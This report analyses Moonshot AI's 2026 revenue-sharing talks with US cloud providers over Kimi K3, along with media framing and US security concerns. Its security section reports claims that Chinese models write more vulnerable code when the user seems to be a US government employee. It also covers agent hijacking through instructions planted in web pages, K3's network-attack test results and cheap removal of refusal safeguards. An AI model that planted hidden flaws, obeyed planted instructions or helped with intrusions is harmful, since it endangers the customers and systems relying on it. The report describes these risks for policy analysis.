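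Global Times took its facts about the talks from Reuters. Its opening sentence kept Reuters' word "blockbuster" for K3, as did the summary in China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Global Times added comments from two named Chinese experts and some unnamed analysts, along with an official statement from July. It quoted nobody at the three cloud companies and did not mention that all of them had declined to comment.

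### The argument in Global Times

The article starts from the idea that American companies choose models on cost and performance. Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said a deal would be the first time the US market cast "a vote on cost performance" for Chinese language models by buying them. Liu Gang, chief economist at the Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, said that the three cloud providers screen models very strictly and that their willingness to discuss a revenue share "proves Kimi K3's irreplaceable value".

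Global Times then contrasted this demand with US policy. Its experts saw a widening gap between what Washington says about Chinese AI and what American industry does. Unnamed analysts added that the US accusations serve to protect the high prices of American developers of closed models.

Tian also said that a revenue share would turn the cloud companies from "mere buyers" into long-term partners, and that a Chinese model would enter mainstream American sales channels as a "rule-setter" for the first time.

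### Had the market voted?

At the end of August, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were negotiating with Moonshot, and none was known to have agreed to pay it anything. The article reports near the top that the talks were at an early stage and might fail, and Tian began his remark about the vote with "If the talks succeed". By the end, he described a rift that widens "amid real market procurement", as if the purchase had already taken place.

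Amazon had been selling Kimi K2 Thinking since December 2025, and 腾讯科技 counted at least ten platforms that already offered K3. 字母榜, a Chinese technology outlet, noted in its commentary *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026) that IBM had added two small DeepSeek models to its business catalogue in February 2025. In August 2026 IBM signed a $240 million contract with Together AI, which offers models including DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, to build inference clusters on IBM's cloud.

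Global Times did not mention this earlier hosting. It would have supported the paper's claim that American companies choose Chinese models on their merits, but weakened its claim of a first. American businesses had been paying to use Chinese models on American clouds for well over a year. Tian's "first time" is correct only if he meant a cloud company paying a Chinese developer, since the earlier licences let the cloud companies use the models for free.

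In the Ramp spending data that Nolan cited, far more businesses still paid Anthropic or OpenAI than paid for a platform serving open and Chinese models.

Liu's inference is weaker than Tian's. The K3 licence required the clouds to negotiate if they wanted to sell the model, so the talks show that they were interested at some price, but not that they had no alternative. They already offered several other open models, and Amazon had added 18 in a single day in December, which makes it hard to see a place in the catalogue as a rare distinction.

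Liu also pointed to K3's low cost, but whether K3 is cheap depends on the comparison. 字母榜 relayed a Reuters calculation from early August that K3 cost about a third as much to use as Anthropic's Fable, but Artificial Analysis had found it more expensive than Claude Opus 4.8 on long office tasks. A revenue share would also work against the price advantage, because the more Moonshot collects from each sale, the less room a host has to sell K3 cheaply. The "rule-setter" part of the argument is therefore in tension with the part about cost.

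### What demand says about the allegations

Global Times reported the American allegations, including theft from Fable and the illegal purchase of Nvidia chips, along with Moonshot's denial. It then called the accusations "groundless" and said this was widely acknowledged. It did not mention that Anthropic had published evidence in February that Moonshot distilled earlier Anthropic models. That evidence makes "groundless" hard to defend.

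The talks have no bearing on whether Moonshot copied an American model. A cloud company may want a good model however the developer trained it, and K3 would presumably be good if Moonshot had copied one of the best American models. The talks did challenge the policy of isolating Chinese developers, but only to a limited extent, because no US rule forbade the cloud companies from hosting K3 or paying for it.

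Global Times also cited, as proof of the rift, nearly 200 American start-ups that had urged the government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. It had used almost the same passage five weeks earlier in *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), so the appeal was a response to the sanctions threatened in July, not to the talks. The appeal is evidence that part of American industry disagreed with Washington. But Anthropic is also part of American industry, and all three companies negotiating with Moonshot had agreed to invest in it.

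### The missing licence

The best support for the "rule-setter" label is the K3 licence, which the Global Times article never mentions. The licence bars large hosts from selling K3 without a contract with Moonshot, and three of the world's biggest companies were now subject to that rule. The article also leaves out Reuters' report that some smaller clouds had already signed such contracts. Global Times could have used these facts to argue that Moonshot was setting the condition for selling K3.

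The contract terms on the share, the data and the audits were all unsettled, and Tian himself named data management and token counting as difficulties. His contrast with "traditional one-time licensing deals" is also wrong about the past, because the cloud companies had paid nothing for the public licence to the earlier Kimi models. Meta was already collecting a share from some companies that hosted its Llama models, so Moonshot did not invent the practice.

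### What Chinese officials said

China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry are not known to have commented on the talks. The official comment at the end of the Global Times article dates from 23 July, a month before Reuters reported the talks. It answered a question from the news agency AFP about the White House accusation against Moonshot, according to the Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 23, 2026*. Lin said that China's AI comes from "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and that China opposes politicising trade and technology. He did not name Moonshot or deny that it had distilled Fable.

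The Commerce Ministry went into more detail on 27 July, arguing that Chinese and American frontier models had been released too close together for the charge to be credible. It also accused American companies of distilling Chinese models. The timing argument is fair for the long first stage of training but much weaker for the fine-tuning at the end.

On 9 September, two weeks after the Reuters report, the ministry responded to new American announcements about distillation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The spokesperson said China's open-source models were open to companies worldwide, including American ones, and spoke of the "inclusive sharing" of AI's achievements.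 Those statements are hard to reconcile with K3, for which Moonshot was asking American hosts to pay up to 30% of their revenue.

Because Xinhua is the state news agency, its reports are good evidence of the government's position but poor evidence that the position is right. The ministry also said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. This agreement may be one reason officials left it to a newspaper to present a private negotiation as a defeat for Washington.

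### Chinese business coverage

Chinese-language business coverage was mostly about money. On the day of the Reuters report, *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026), published by 凤凰网, the news portal of Hong Kong's Phoenix Television, relayed the facts along with the blacklist threat, the distillation charge and the denial. It concluded that Moonshot's challenge had shifted from whether its model could compete to how the parties would divide the revenue.

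字母榜 published its commentary about six hours before the Global Times article and interpreted the same news much more cautiously. It described Moonshot as sitting at two American tables, one where officials discussed restricting it and one where companies discussed paying it. It argued that the American cloud companies had come to need cheap Chinese models, just as Chinese companies expanding abroad need American cloud services. But it said it was too early to conclude that Chinese developers could turn this demand into bargaining power, since Amazon may not accept a fee that small platforms accept.

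中国新闻周刊's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026) was even more doubtful. The magazine, known in English as China Newsweek, interviewed the angel investor Guo Tao, who thought 30% was probably Moonshot's upper limit and would be very hard to get. The cloud companies have the computing power, the customers and plenty of substitute models. Moonshot needs them because their customers have already completed the purchasing and security checks that a Chinese start-up would otherwise face one company at a time. But the magazine saw a reason for the cloud companies to pay, because a customer who comes for K3 may stay and buy storage, databases and security services, in which Moonshot has no share.

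Guo also asked what the percentage would apply to, which could matter more than the percentage itself. A contract may apply the share to everything customers pay, or only to what remains after the host's direct costs. On $100 of K3 sales that cost the host $60 to serve, an announced 30% share could mean $30 for Moonshot, or $12 (30% of the remaining $40) if the host deducts its costs first.

The boldest of the business pieces was Niu Jinpeng's (2026) guest column on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, *微软、谷歌、亚马逊三大云巨头，现在要给Kimi交模型税了！*. It called the share a "model tax" and likened Moonshot's strategy to Google's with Android, in that both companies give software away and then charge once others depend on it. The comparison is loose, because Google earned its Android money largely from an app store and services it ran itself, whereas Moonshot would run nothing on the American clouds.

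Niu considered 20 to 30% a reasonable range and cited the 20% share that Microsoft used to pay OpenAI, his closest precedent for a cloud provider paying a developer. He also reported that the two companies had ended those payments in April 2026, four months before the talks became public, and that OpenAI still pays Microsoft.

Like Global Times, Niu took pride in the reversal of roles, with American companies now being asked to pay a Chinese one, but he spent much more of his piece on what could go wrong. He wrote that the cloud companies could promote rival open models, fall back on models from their own labs or partners, or cite political risk to push the price down. He also suggested that CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, might step in, though a hosting contract that gives Moonshot no stake in an American business would probably fall outside its authority. A security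 review of customer data or new controls on open models seem more likely.

Niu also saw the talks as part of Moonshot's preparations for its listing. The company was seeking a $50 billion valuation before going public, and he argued that investors would find a story about collecting fees on American clouds more persuasive than any financial figures. He thought the story would persuade investors as long as negotiations continued, whatever the cloud companies eventually agreed to pay.

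These commentators worried about Moonshot's bargaining position and American regulators. None argued that China should keep its strongest models at home, which would have had little practical effect for K3 once its weights were online.

Readership explains the difference in tone, and state ownership does not. Global Times was writing in English, largely for foreigners, while the business outlets were writing for Chinese readers who wanted to know whether Moonshot would make money. 中国新闻周刊 and Yicai are also state-owned, the first through China News Service, a state news agency, and the second through Shanghai Media Group. Yet *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026), Yicai's September report that revenue sharing with Amazon had taken effect, ran to three sentences and drew no political lesson. The business press was less useful on the sensitive distillation charge, which 中国新闻周刊 and Niu left out. None of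 these pieces examined Anthropic's evidence.

### Voice of America

Readers of Chinese could also get the news from Voice of America (VOA), which the US government funds. US law requires VOA's news to be accurate and objective, but also requires VOA to present US policy, so its choice of emphasis deserves the same scrutiny as a Chinese state outlet's.

VOA (2026) led its Chinese-language report of 26 August with national security. In an English translation by China Money Network, VOA asks whether American technology giants would be giving distribution, computing power and revenue to a company under scrutiny by US officials. It then recounts the July accusations and includes Moonshot's denial. The translated report quotes no official or expert who objected to the talks themselves. The security framing is VOA's own, based on statements Kratsios and Bessent had made a month earlier about how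 Moonshot developed K3.

Two parts of that worry are sound, since a deal would bring Moonshot customers and income. It would help with computing power only indirectly, by leaving more of Moonshot's own scarce chips free for research. Amazon would use its chips to serve its own customers, and Moonshot could not train a model on them.

Like the Global Times article, the translated VOA report does not mention that American cloud providers had been selling Chinese models for more than a year. Without that history, Global Times could present the talks as a Chinese breakthrough into the American market, and VOA could present them as a new security problem.

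## September to December 2026: what the talks produced

Amazon began selling K3 through Bedrock in mid-September 2026, about three weeks after Reuters reported the talks. Chinese media wrote that Amazon would share the revenue with Moonshot. Microsoft announced a later Moonshot model, K3.1 Pro, in November. Google had not released a managed API for either model by 23 November.

| Company | What customers could buy | Evidence of a revenue share with Moonshot |
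|---|---|---|
| Amazon | K3 on Bedrock, from mid-September | Two Chinese news items, probably from one source |
| Microsoft | K3 run by Fireworks, from July; K3.1 Pro, announced on 5 November | A passing claim in one of those items |
| Google | Machines on which to install K3, from July | The same passing claim |
| Alibaba Cloud | K3 on its Bailian platform, by 21 September | Both items, which call the arrangement "similar" |

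### Kimi K3 on Bedrock

Amazon listed K3 among the previous week's launches in its weekly product roundup of 21 September, reprinted in Releasebot's *Amazon Web Services Updates & Release Notes* (2026). It called the model "generally available", meaning a finished product rather than a preview, and recommended it for long coding sessions and work across many documents. The roundup did not include a price, a list of regions or any mention of paying Moonshot.

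K3 is the first open-weight model on Bedrock with explicit prompt caching. The customer marks where the repeated part of a prompt ends, and Amazon stores the result of processing the text up to that mark. This suits K3 unusually well because a host can reuse the model's running summary only if it saved a copy at exactly the right point.

Suppose a coding assistant sends the same 100,000 tokens of instructions and files with each of 20 messages. At Moonshot's own prices, processing them in full every time costs $6. With caching, the first message costs $0.30 and the other 19 cost $0.57 in total, or $0.87 for all 20. A 30% share for Moonshot would fall from $1.80 to $0.26. Amazon's prices may differ, and some hosts charge extra for storing the text. Caching therefore reduces both what customers pay and what Moonshot earns per task, though customers could offset Moonshot's loss by using the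 model more.

In late August, Reuters' sources still described the talks as at an early stage, according to China Economic Review. Either Amazon and Moonshot moved quickly after that, or their talks were already further along than Moonshot's talks with Microsoft and Google.

Moonshot and Amazon already had a broad partnership before the talks. IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026) described it on 10 July, six days before Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot was using Amazon's data centres in several regions to serve Kimi abroad, so it was Amazon's customer as well as its supplier. Amazon was working to bring more of the newest Kimi models to Bedrock, and the companies planned joint products for finance, health care and manufacturing. The article reads like a company announcement and quotes only Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, so it is better evidence of what the companies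 intended than of how much they sold. Still, it suggests that the August talks with Amazon were more about the terms for K3 than about whether Amazon wanted the model.

Moonshot had also started selling through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for other companies' software. Sellers on such marketplaces normally set the price and the platform keeps a fee, the reverse of the split Moonshot wanted on Bedrock. Moonshot could therefore earn money from Amazon's customers even without a share of the revenue from K3's listing on Bedrock.

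The K3 licence required Amazon to sign a separate agreement before selling the model, and a company with Amazon's legal department is very unlikely to have launched K3 without one. The launch is therefore strong evidence that a contract exists, but weaker evidence that Amazon pays Moonshot a percentage, because the licence leaves the price open. A flat fee or a discount on the computing power that Moonshot rents from Amazon would also satisfy it.

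The contract may also have made Amazon a "certified inference partner", the status that exempts a host's customers from the duties in the K3 licence. If so, the maker of a very successful app that calls K3 through Bedrock would not have to display the model's name.

### Two news items, probably one source

The claim that Amazon is sharing revenue rests on two short items published on 21 September. The technology site TMTPost published *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* at 14:25, and Yicai published its item at 14:36. Both said that the rumoured revenue sharing between Kimi and overseas clouds had formally taken effect with K3's arrival on Bedrock.

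The two texts match almost word for word. TMTPost introduces its account of the deals with "it is understood", and Yicai with "Yicai has learned", but neither names a source. Both probably worked from the same statement, most likely from Moonshot, which would know the terms and had a listing to promote. That makes the claim credible, but the second report adds very little confirmation to the first.

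The TMTPost and Yicai reports differ in one important clause. According to TMTPost, this was the first time a Chinese developer had supplied models to "the world's three largest cloud providers" under a revenue share. Yicai's report doesn't include that clause, so either TMTPost added it or Yicai cut it.

The rest of TMTPost's item gives the clause little support. Like Yicai, it says Moonshot is "advancing" revenue-sharing cooperation with several overseas clouds, which can describe talks still under way. Amazon is the only company that either item names as having launched K3 outside China. Yicai's narrower version better fits the evidence from that day and the following two months.

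According to both items, the clouds share revenue with Moonshot based on how much customers call the model. This arrangement would probably exclude customers who rent machines from Amazon and install K3 themselves, because Amazon does not meter their requests to the model.

The phrase still allows two kinds of contract. Amazon could pay a percentage of what customers spend on those calls, or a fixed amount per million tokens. A fixed amount would work like a share of the list price, because customer discounts wouldn't reduce what Amazon owed Moonshot.

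Amazon advertised $100 in free credits for new customers in the same roundup as K3. If those credits cover K3, and Amazon owes Moonshot a fixed amount set at 30% of the list price, Amazon could owe up to $30 for a customer who had spent nothing. The word "share" in both items suggests a percentage instead, but a short news item is weak evidence of a contract's wording.

### Alibaba Cloud

Moonshot has a comparable arrangement with Alibaba Cloud in China. Yicai reported that K3 was on sale in Bailian, Alibaba Cloud's model catalogue, and that the two companies had agreed on "similar" cooperation, citing official information from Bailian. TMTPost added that K3 was available on Bailian before Bedrock. Neither report gives a percentage for Alibaba.

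If Alibaba does pay a share, Moonshot had a large cloud company under contract before Amazon launched K3, which would have been useful in the talks with the American companies. But the contract would be a weak precedent for them. Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot, so it would recover some of what it pays through the higher value of its stake. It also wanted large hosts to pay for its own Qwen3.8-Max, so it could hardly object to the principle of paying for K3.

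US sanctions would also affect this deal less. If Washington blocked Moonshot, Amazon could not legally pay it, but the sanctions would not directly forbid a Chinese company to do so, although Alibaba has American business to protect. Moonshot is about to sell shares, and while Alibaba Cloud may bring in less income than American clouds could, that income is harder for Washington to cut off.

### Microsoft and Kimi K3.1 Pro

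Microsoft had offered K3 through Fireworks since July, as TechNode reported at the time, and in early September its catalogue still listed Fireworks as the company running the model. Microsoft continued to add and publicise Moonshot's newest models after the talks were reported. On 5 November, ten weeks after that report, it published a post on its Foundry blog titled "Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes to Microsoft Foundry".

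The announcement's title fits both ways Microsoft has sold Kimi. A model "comes to" the Foundry catalogue whether Microsoft or a partner runs it, so the announcement alone does not show that Microsoft agreed to pay Moonshot.

Microsoft lets customers who have reserved computing capacity move it between the models it hosts itself, such as the earlier K2.7 Code. A company could therefore shift some of its capacity from an OpenAI model to K2.7 Code without a new purchase. With K3, however, Microsoft sends customer data to Fireworks.

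The two arrangements also differ in who would owe Moonshot money. If Moonshot released K3.1 Pro under the same terms as K3, Microsoft would need its own contract with Moonshot to run the model. If Fireworks ran it instead, Fireworks would need the contract, and Moonshot's income would depend on how much Microsoft passed on to Fireworks. For example, if customers spent $1 million on the model through Foundry and Microsoft kept 10%, Fireworks would receive $900,000. A 30% share of that is $270,000, compared with $300,000 if the share were based on what customers paid. Moonshot would lose a little on each sale, but Microsoft would avoid directly paying a company that the White House had accused of theft.

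Microsoft could also have signed with Moonshot and still preferred Fireworks' engineering. But the only published claim that Microsoft agreed to share revenue is TMTPost's phrase about the three largest clouds, and nothing in Microsoft's catalogue in September supported that claim.

### Google after the talks

By 23 November, nearly four months after Moonshot published K3's weights, Google Cloud had announced no managed API for K3 or K3.1 in its release notes. It had released one for K2 Thinking within two weeks of Moonshot publishing that model's weights.

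The Google Cloud notes are good evidence about managed APIs, because Google recorded even a minor update to a DeepSeek model there. They are unreliable for self-deployment, because Google published its template for installing K3 on 27 July without an entry in the notes and could have added a template for K3.1 in the same way.

Google had also scheduled its managed K2 Thinking to close on 21 October, and the later notes contain no postponement. If Google kept to that date, customers could no longer buy any Moonshot model from it by the token. In its AWS documentation, Amazon commits not to retire K2.5, an older Kimi model, before 27 January 2027.

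Five Chinese developers had models on Google's list of closures for that day. Google soon added newer managed models from two of them, all as previews: Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on 24 August, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 14 October and the update to the DeepSeek model on 16 November. The notes from July to late November show no new managed model from the other three, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba.

In the licence comparison by Tencent's technology news site, only those three developers required large hosts to get permission or sign a contract for their newest models. DeepSeek required neither, and Zhipu required only a security review. The licence terms therefore predict Google's choices better than Chinese origin or the Entity List, which includes Zhipu but not Moonshot. But five developers are a small sample and Google gave no reasons, so price and the risk of sanctions remain possible explanations.

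Between 1 September and 9 November, Google added five new Claude models, which it can offer only by agreement with Anthropic, so it had no general objection to contracts with outside developers. If Moonshot's terms put Google off, it objected to something more specific than having to negotiate.

Google also had a substitute, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It reads text and images, handles up to a million tokens and is meant for coding and agents, much the same work Moonshot built K3 to do. A Google customer who wanted a Chinese model for a long programming job could use it and pay by the token. It may well be weaker than K3, but having it made Google's need to accept Moonshot's price less urgent.

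The notes show that Google was not selling K3 as a managed API when TMTPost counted the three largest clouds among Moonshot's revenue-sharing partners. This does not establish that the talks with Google failed. The companies may still have been negotiating in late November, or may have agreed on something that Google had not yet launched.

### The terms and the income

Amazon and Moonshot have not announced what percentage applies on Bedrock. It could be the 30% that Moonshot had sought, or much less. Amazon was the largest of the cloud companies in the talks and already had a broad partnership with Moonshot, so it had a stronger case for a discount than a small host. But it was also the only one of the three to launch its own K3 service in September, and Moonshot may have charged for that head start. The length of the contract, any minimum payment and any exclusive rights are also unknown.

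Amazon's general policy partly answers whether Moonshot receives customers' data. In *Let AI Power Your Global Ambitions*, a marketing page that predates K3 and features K2.5, AWS promises not to share customers' data with the developers of the open-weight models it manages. If the promise also covers K3, Moonshot receives neither prompts nor answers from Bedrock, and Amazon did not grant the most sensitive request Moonshot might have made in the talks.

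Under the promise, Amazon could probably still give Moonshot monthly totals of tokens and revenue, which Moonshot needs to check its payments. It is not public whether Moonshot may send in an auditor or has to accept Amazon's count.

Neither company has published K3's sales on Bedrock, so the deal could be a major or minor source of income for Moonshot. If customers spent $5 million a month on K3 there, Moonshot would earn $9 million a year at a 15% share and $18 million at 30%. That is 4.5% or 9% of the annualised revenue Kimi had reached by the end of April. Moonshot would have almost no computing costs on this income, but it would be far too little to support a $50 billion valuation. To earn $100 million a year at 30%, Moonshot would need Bedrock's customers to spend about $28 million on K3 every month.

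Moonshot's stock-market listing may eventually produce firmer numbers. The company reportedly filed its Hong Kong application confidentially, but it must publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public there. These prospectuses normally state how much revenue comes from the five largest customers, often under labels such as "Customer A". Investors could then see whether a cloud company was one of Moonshot's main sources of income, though they might still have to guess which one and at what percentage.

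## August to December 2026: US security and policy scrutiny of the hosting

American officials and analysts had five main worries about Chinese models such as K3: that customers' data would reach China, that the weights might contain hidden faults, that hackers would misuse the model, that payments would reward a company accused of theft, and that businesses would come to depend on it. Running K3 on an American cloud removes most of the risk to data but does not address faults in the weights, and a revenue share adds a new stream of payments to Moonshot. No binding rule against hosting is known to have resulted from these worries by early December 2026.

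### Customer data

The risk to data is greatest when Moonshot runs the model itself. *Kimi Claw*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined an agent service that Moonshot hosts for paying subscribers. Such an agent can run commands on a computer and move files. The institute warned that the service could expose commercial information, personal data and legal documents if employees used it at work.

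Who operates the machines matters more than where they are. Moonshot serves Kimi abroad from Amazon's data centres, so a prompt sent to Moonshot's service may stay on an American company's hardware, but Moonshot can still read it. On Bedrock, Amazon operates the model and Moonshot has no part in the exchange.

Two House committees critical of Chinese AI acknowledged in November that American hosting makes users' data much less likely to go directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

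The talks could have weakened that protection because, as Nolan noted, data access and token audits were both unsettled in August. A customer list, for example, would show Moonshot which American firms used K3 on their code. Technical support could also leak customer data. When K3 fails on a customer's request, the quickest way for Amazon to get help is to send Moonshot the request. A careful contract would require Amazon's engineers to try reproducing the fault with invented text first.

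American hosting also leaves the risk of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page in the hope that an AI agent will obey them. The model only produces text, but the customer's software may act on that text by opening web pages or sending files. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking than other Chinese open models it had evaluated. Customers are mostly responsible for preventing hijacking, and can restrict what the agent may open and where it may send data.

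### Hidden faults in the weights

Amazon runs the same weights that Moonshot trained, so moving K3 to an American data centre does not change how it writes code. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, considers this a massive risk because AI is coming to write most of the world's software. Froman (2026) interviewed him for *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* in the week Moonshot published the weights. McGuire said there was evidence that Chinese models are more likely to put vulnerabilities into code when the user appears to be a US government employee. A company could try to train this behaviour out of an open model, but he argued that it could not confirm that the training had worked, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by looking at its weights.

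The House committees cited a related finding by independent researchers that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This could be sabotage or a side effect of training the models to avoid those topics, but customers would get less secure code in either case.

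A cloud company could test K3 for this before selling it. It could give the model the same programming tasks twice, once with a neutral description and once with a line saying that the software is for a US agency, and count the security holes in each set of answers. If 20% of the neutral answers and 25% of the US agency answers had a hole, the tester would need about 1,100 tasks with each description to detect the difference reliably. The test would reveal only the triggers that someone thinks to try, and this limitation is the strongest part of McGuire's argument.

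McGuire cited no such test of K3. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but that finding was about ability. The American and British governments' joint test of K3 in July measured whether the model could attack software, not whether it would write weak software for a customer. Moonshot has not disclosed K3's training data or how it collected the data, as NVIDIA notes in its catalogue, so outsiders cannot search the data for the cause of a fault either.

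Open weights make testing easier, because anyone with the hardware can keep running new tests on the same K3 that Amazon sells, and Moonshot cannot alter Amazon's copy from Beijing. Customers can also review the code K3 writes, as banks and software companies already do with code from human programmers. But review catches only some faults, and a company that buys K3 to write far more code will have far more to review.

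Political bias is a smaller problem for most cloud customers. The chairmen of the two House committees argued that a model brings its developers' priorities and assumptions into a business. This hardly matters for a task like extracting dates from invoices, though it does matter if K3 is answering schoolchildren's questions about Taiwan.

### Hacking with K3

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint test of K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at it.

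They used two tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, and it earns credit for every stage it reaches. The last stage lets the attacker run any program on the target.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

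| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Ability to run any program on the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The samples are small, so even with no successes in 41 tries, K3's true success rate at the last stage could be as high as about 7%. The network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no defenders and alarms had no consequences. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

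K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The gap in the table therefore overstates the American models' advantage for an ordinary criminal, because they would often refuse requests that K3 would help with.

An attack is also cheap to repeat. At Moonshot's prices, a million tokens of typical coding work cost about $0.71. If a network attack used a similar mix of tokens, a full attempt would cost about $71, and an attacker who succeeded one time in ten would spend about $710 per success.

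When Amazon offers K3 through a managed API, it can screen requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It sees much less of what the model does when a customer rents bare machines and installs K3. A user with a copy of the weights can also remove safeguards altogether. Bot Mutiny cites an estimate that it cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The danger of misuse is therefore a much stronger argument against publishing the weights of models that are good at hacking than against letting Amazon run one.

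Another open model soon replaced K3 as the most worrying. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the two chairmen wrote that an American AI developer had found Zhipu's newest model comparable in September to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They also described attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on hosting by American clouds would have hindered the attacker only if the model was running on an American cloud.

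### Money for an accused company

In August, Voice of America asked whether American companies should give revenue to a firm under official scrutiny. The objection became stronger on 8 September, shortly before Amazon put K3 on Bedrock. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that day named Moonshot among six Chinese companies that had distilled American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

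International demand has become the source of growth for such companies because Chinese customers pay little for text models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the Shanghai AI conference where Moonshot promoted K3. McGuire wants Washington to use this dependence on foreign customers. He doubts that the United States can stop distillation completely and would instead make it hard for the companies to profit, partly by keeping them from serving their models around the world.

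Some of the money would belong indirectly to the Chinese state. WireScreen (2026), a company that traces corporate ownership, found that 18 government bodies indirectly held a combined 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company through funds and partnerships. The national pension fund had the largest stake, at 7.4%. If Amazon paid Moonshot $300,000 and all of it became profit for the Beijing company, the state bodies' share would be about $54,000. An indirect stake of this size, spread across 18 bodies, is evidence of a financial interest but not of control.

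Moonshot could also spend its income on computing power. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported in November that the company wanted to rent Nvidia chips in Europe, which American law did not prevent. Income from Bedrock could therefore help pay to train the next Kimi model on chips that Moonshot is not allowed to buy.

This objection is specific to the K3 contracts. Amazon could sell K2 Thinking without paying Moonshot, and Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the companies the House committees investigated, said they had never paid a Chinese model developer. A government can also act more directly on this objection than on the others, because it can forbid payments even when it can no longer recall the weights.

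### Dependence

The House chairmen compared Chinese models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

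Their own evidence from DoorDash gives a milder picture. The food-delivery company told them it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Replacing one, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but DoorDash said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

K3 on Bedrock should usually be in the easier group. A customer who sends it ordinary requests can switch to another model in the catalogue with some adjustment to the prompts. A company that trained its own model on top of K3, as the legal software firm Harvey did, would have to repeat that training on a different base model and retest the result.

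Hosting by a large cloud also makes the use of Chinese models easier to trace. The committees found this use hard to track because a company can download weights without dealing with the developer. Amazon bills every K3 customer, so if the US government ordered American companies to stop using the model, Amazon could use its accounts to list those affected. No such list exists for companies that downloaded the weights from Hugging Face.

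The chairmen also worried about what Chinese developers might do once customers depended on them. They pointed to new licences that make some large users negotiate separate agreements, as K3's does. They added that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction could keep a future Kimi model from American customers, but they would still have their existing copies of K3. A large host is more exposed than its customers because it can sell the model only while Moonshot agrees to it.

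### McGuire's ban and the replies to it

McGuire proposed the most far-reaching measures. The Commerce Department's ICTS rules allow it to prohibit transactions involving foreign information technology on national-security grounds. He noted that the United States had already banned the sale of Chinese companies' cars, robots and routers, and wanted all Chinese AI models treated similarly, whether or not their weights were public.

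His proposal would ban American businesses from using Chinese AI companies' own APIs, ban American clouds from hosting Chinese models for customers, and use export controls to stop anyone in the world from running Chinese models on American AI chips. The table applies these measures to K3.

| Way of using K3 | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own API | The ban on dealing with Chinese AI companies |
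| Bedrock, or Fireworks through Microsoft | The ban on hosting by American clouds |
| A customer's own copy on machines rented from Google or Amazon | Possibly the ban on hosting |
| A host abroad that uses Nvidia chips | The export controls |
| A private person's download | Nothing; McGuire would not punish individuals |

The third row matters most for Google, which offered K3 only in that form. Google had published its template and recipes the same week. McGuire's wording does not make clear whether renting out the machines and supplying the instructions would count as hosting.

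American industry argued against restricting open models. In July, twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, arguing that restrictions would drive innovation abroad and leave the field to China. Several signatories had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Google were negotiating with Moonshot a month later. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated banning open weights.

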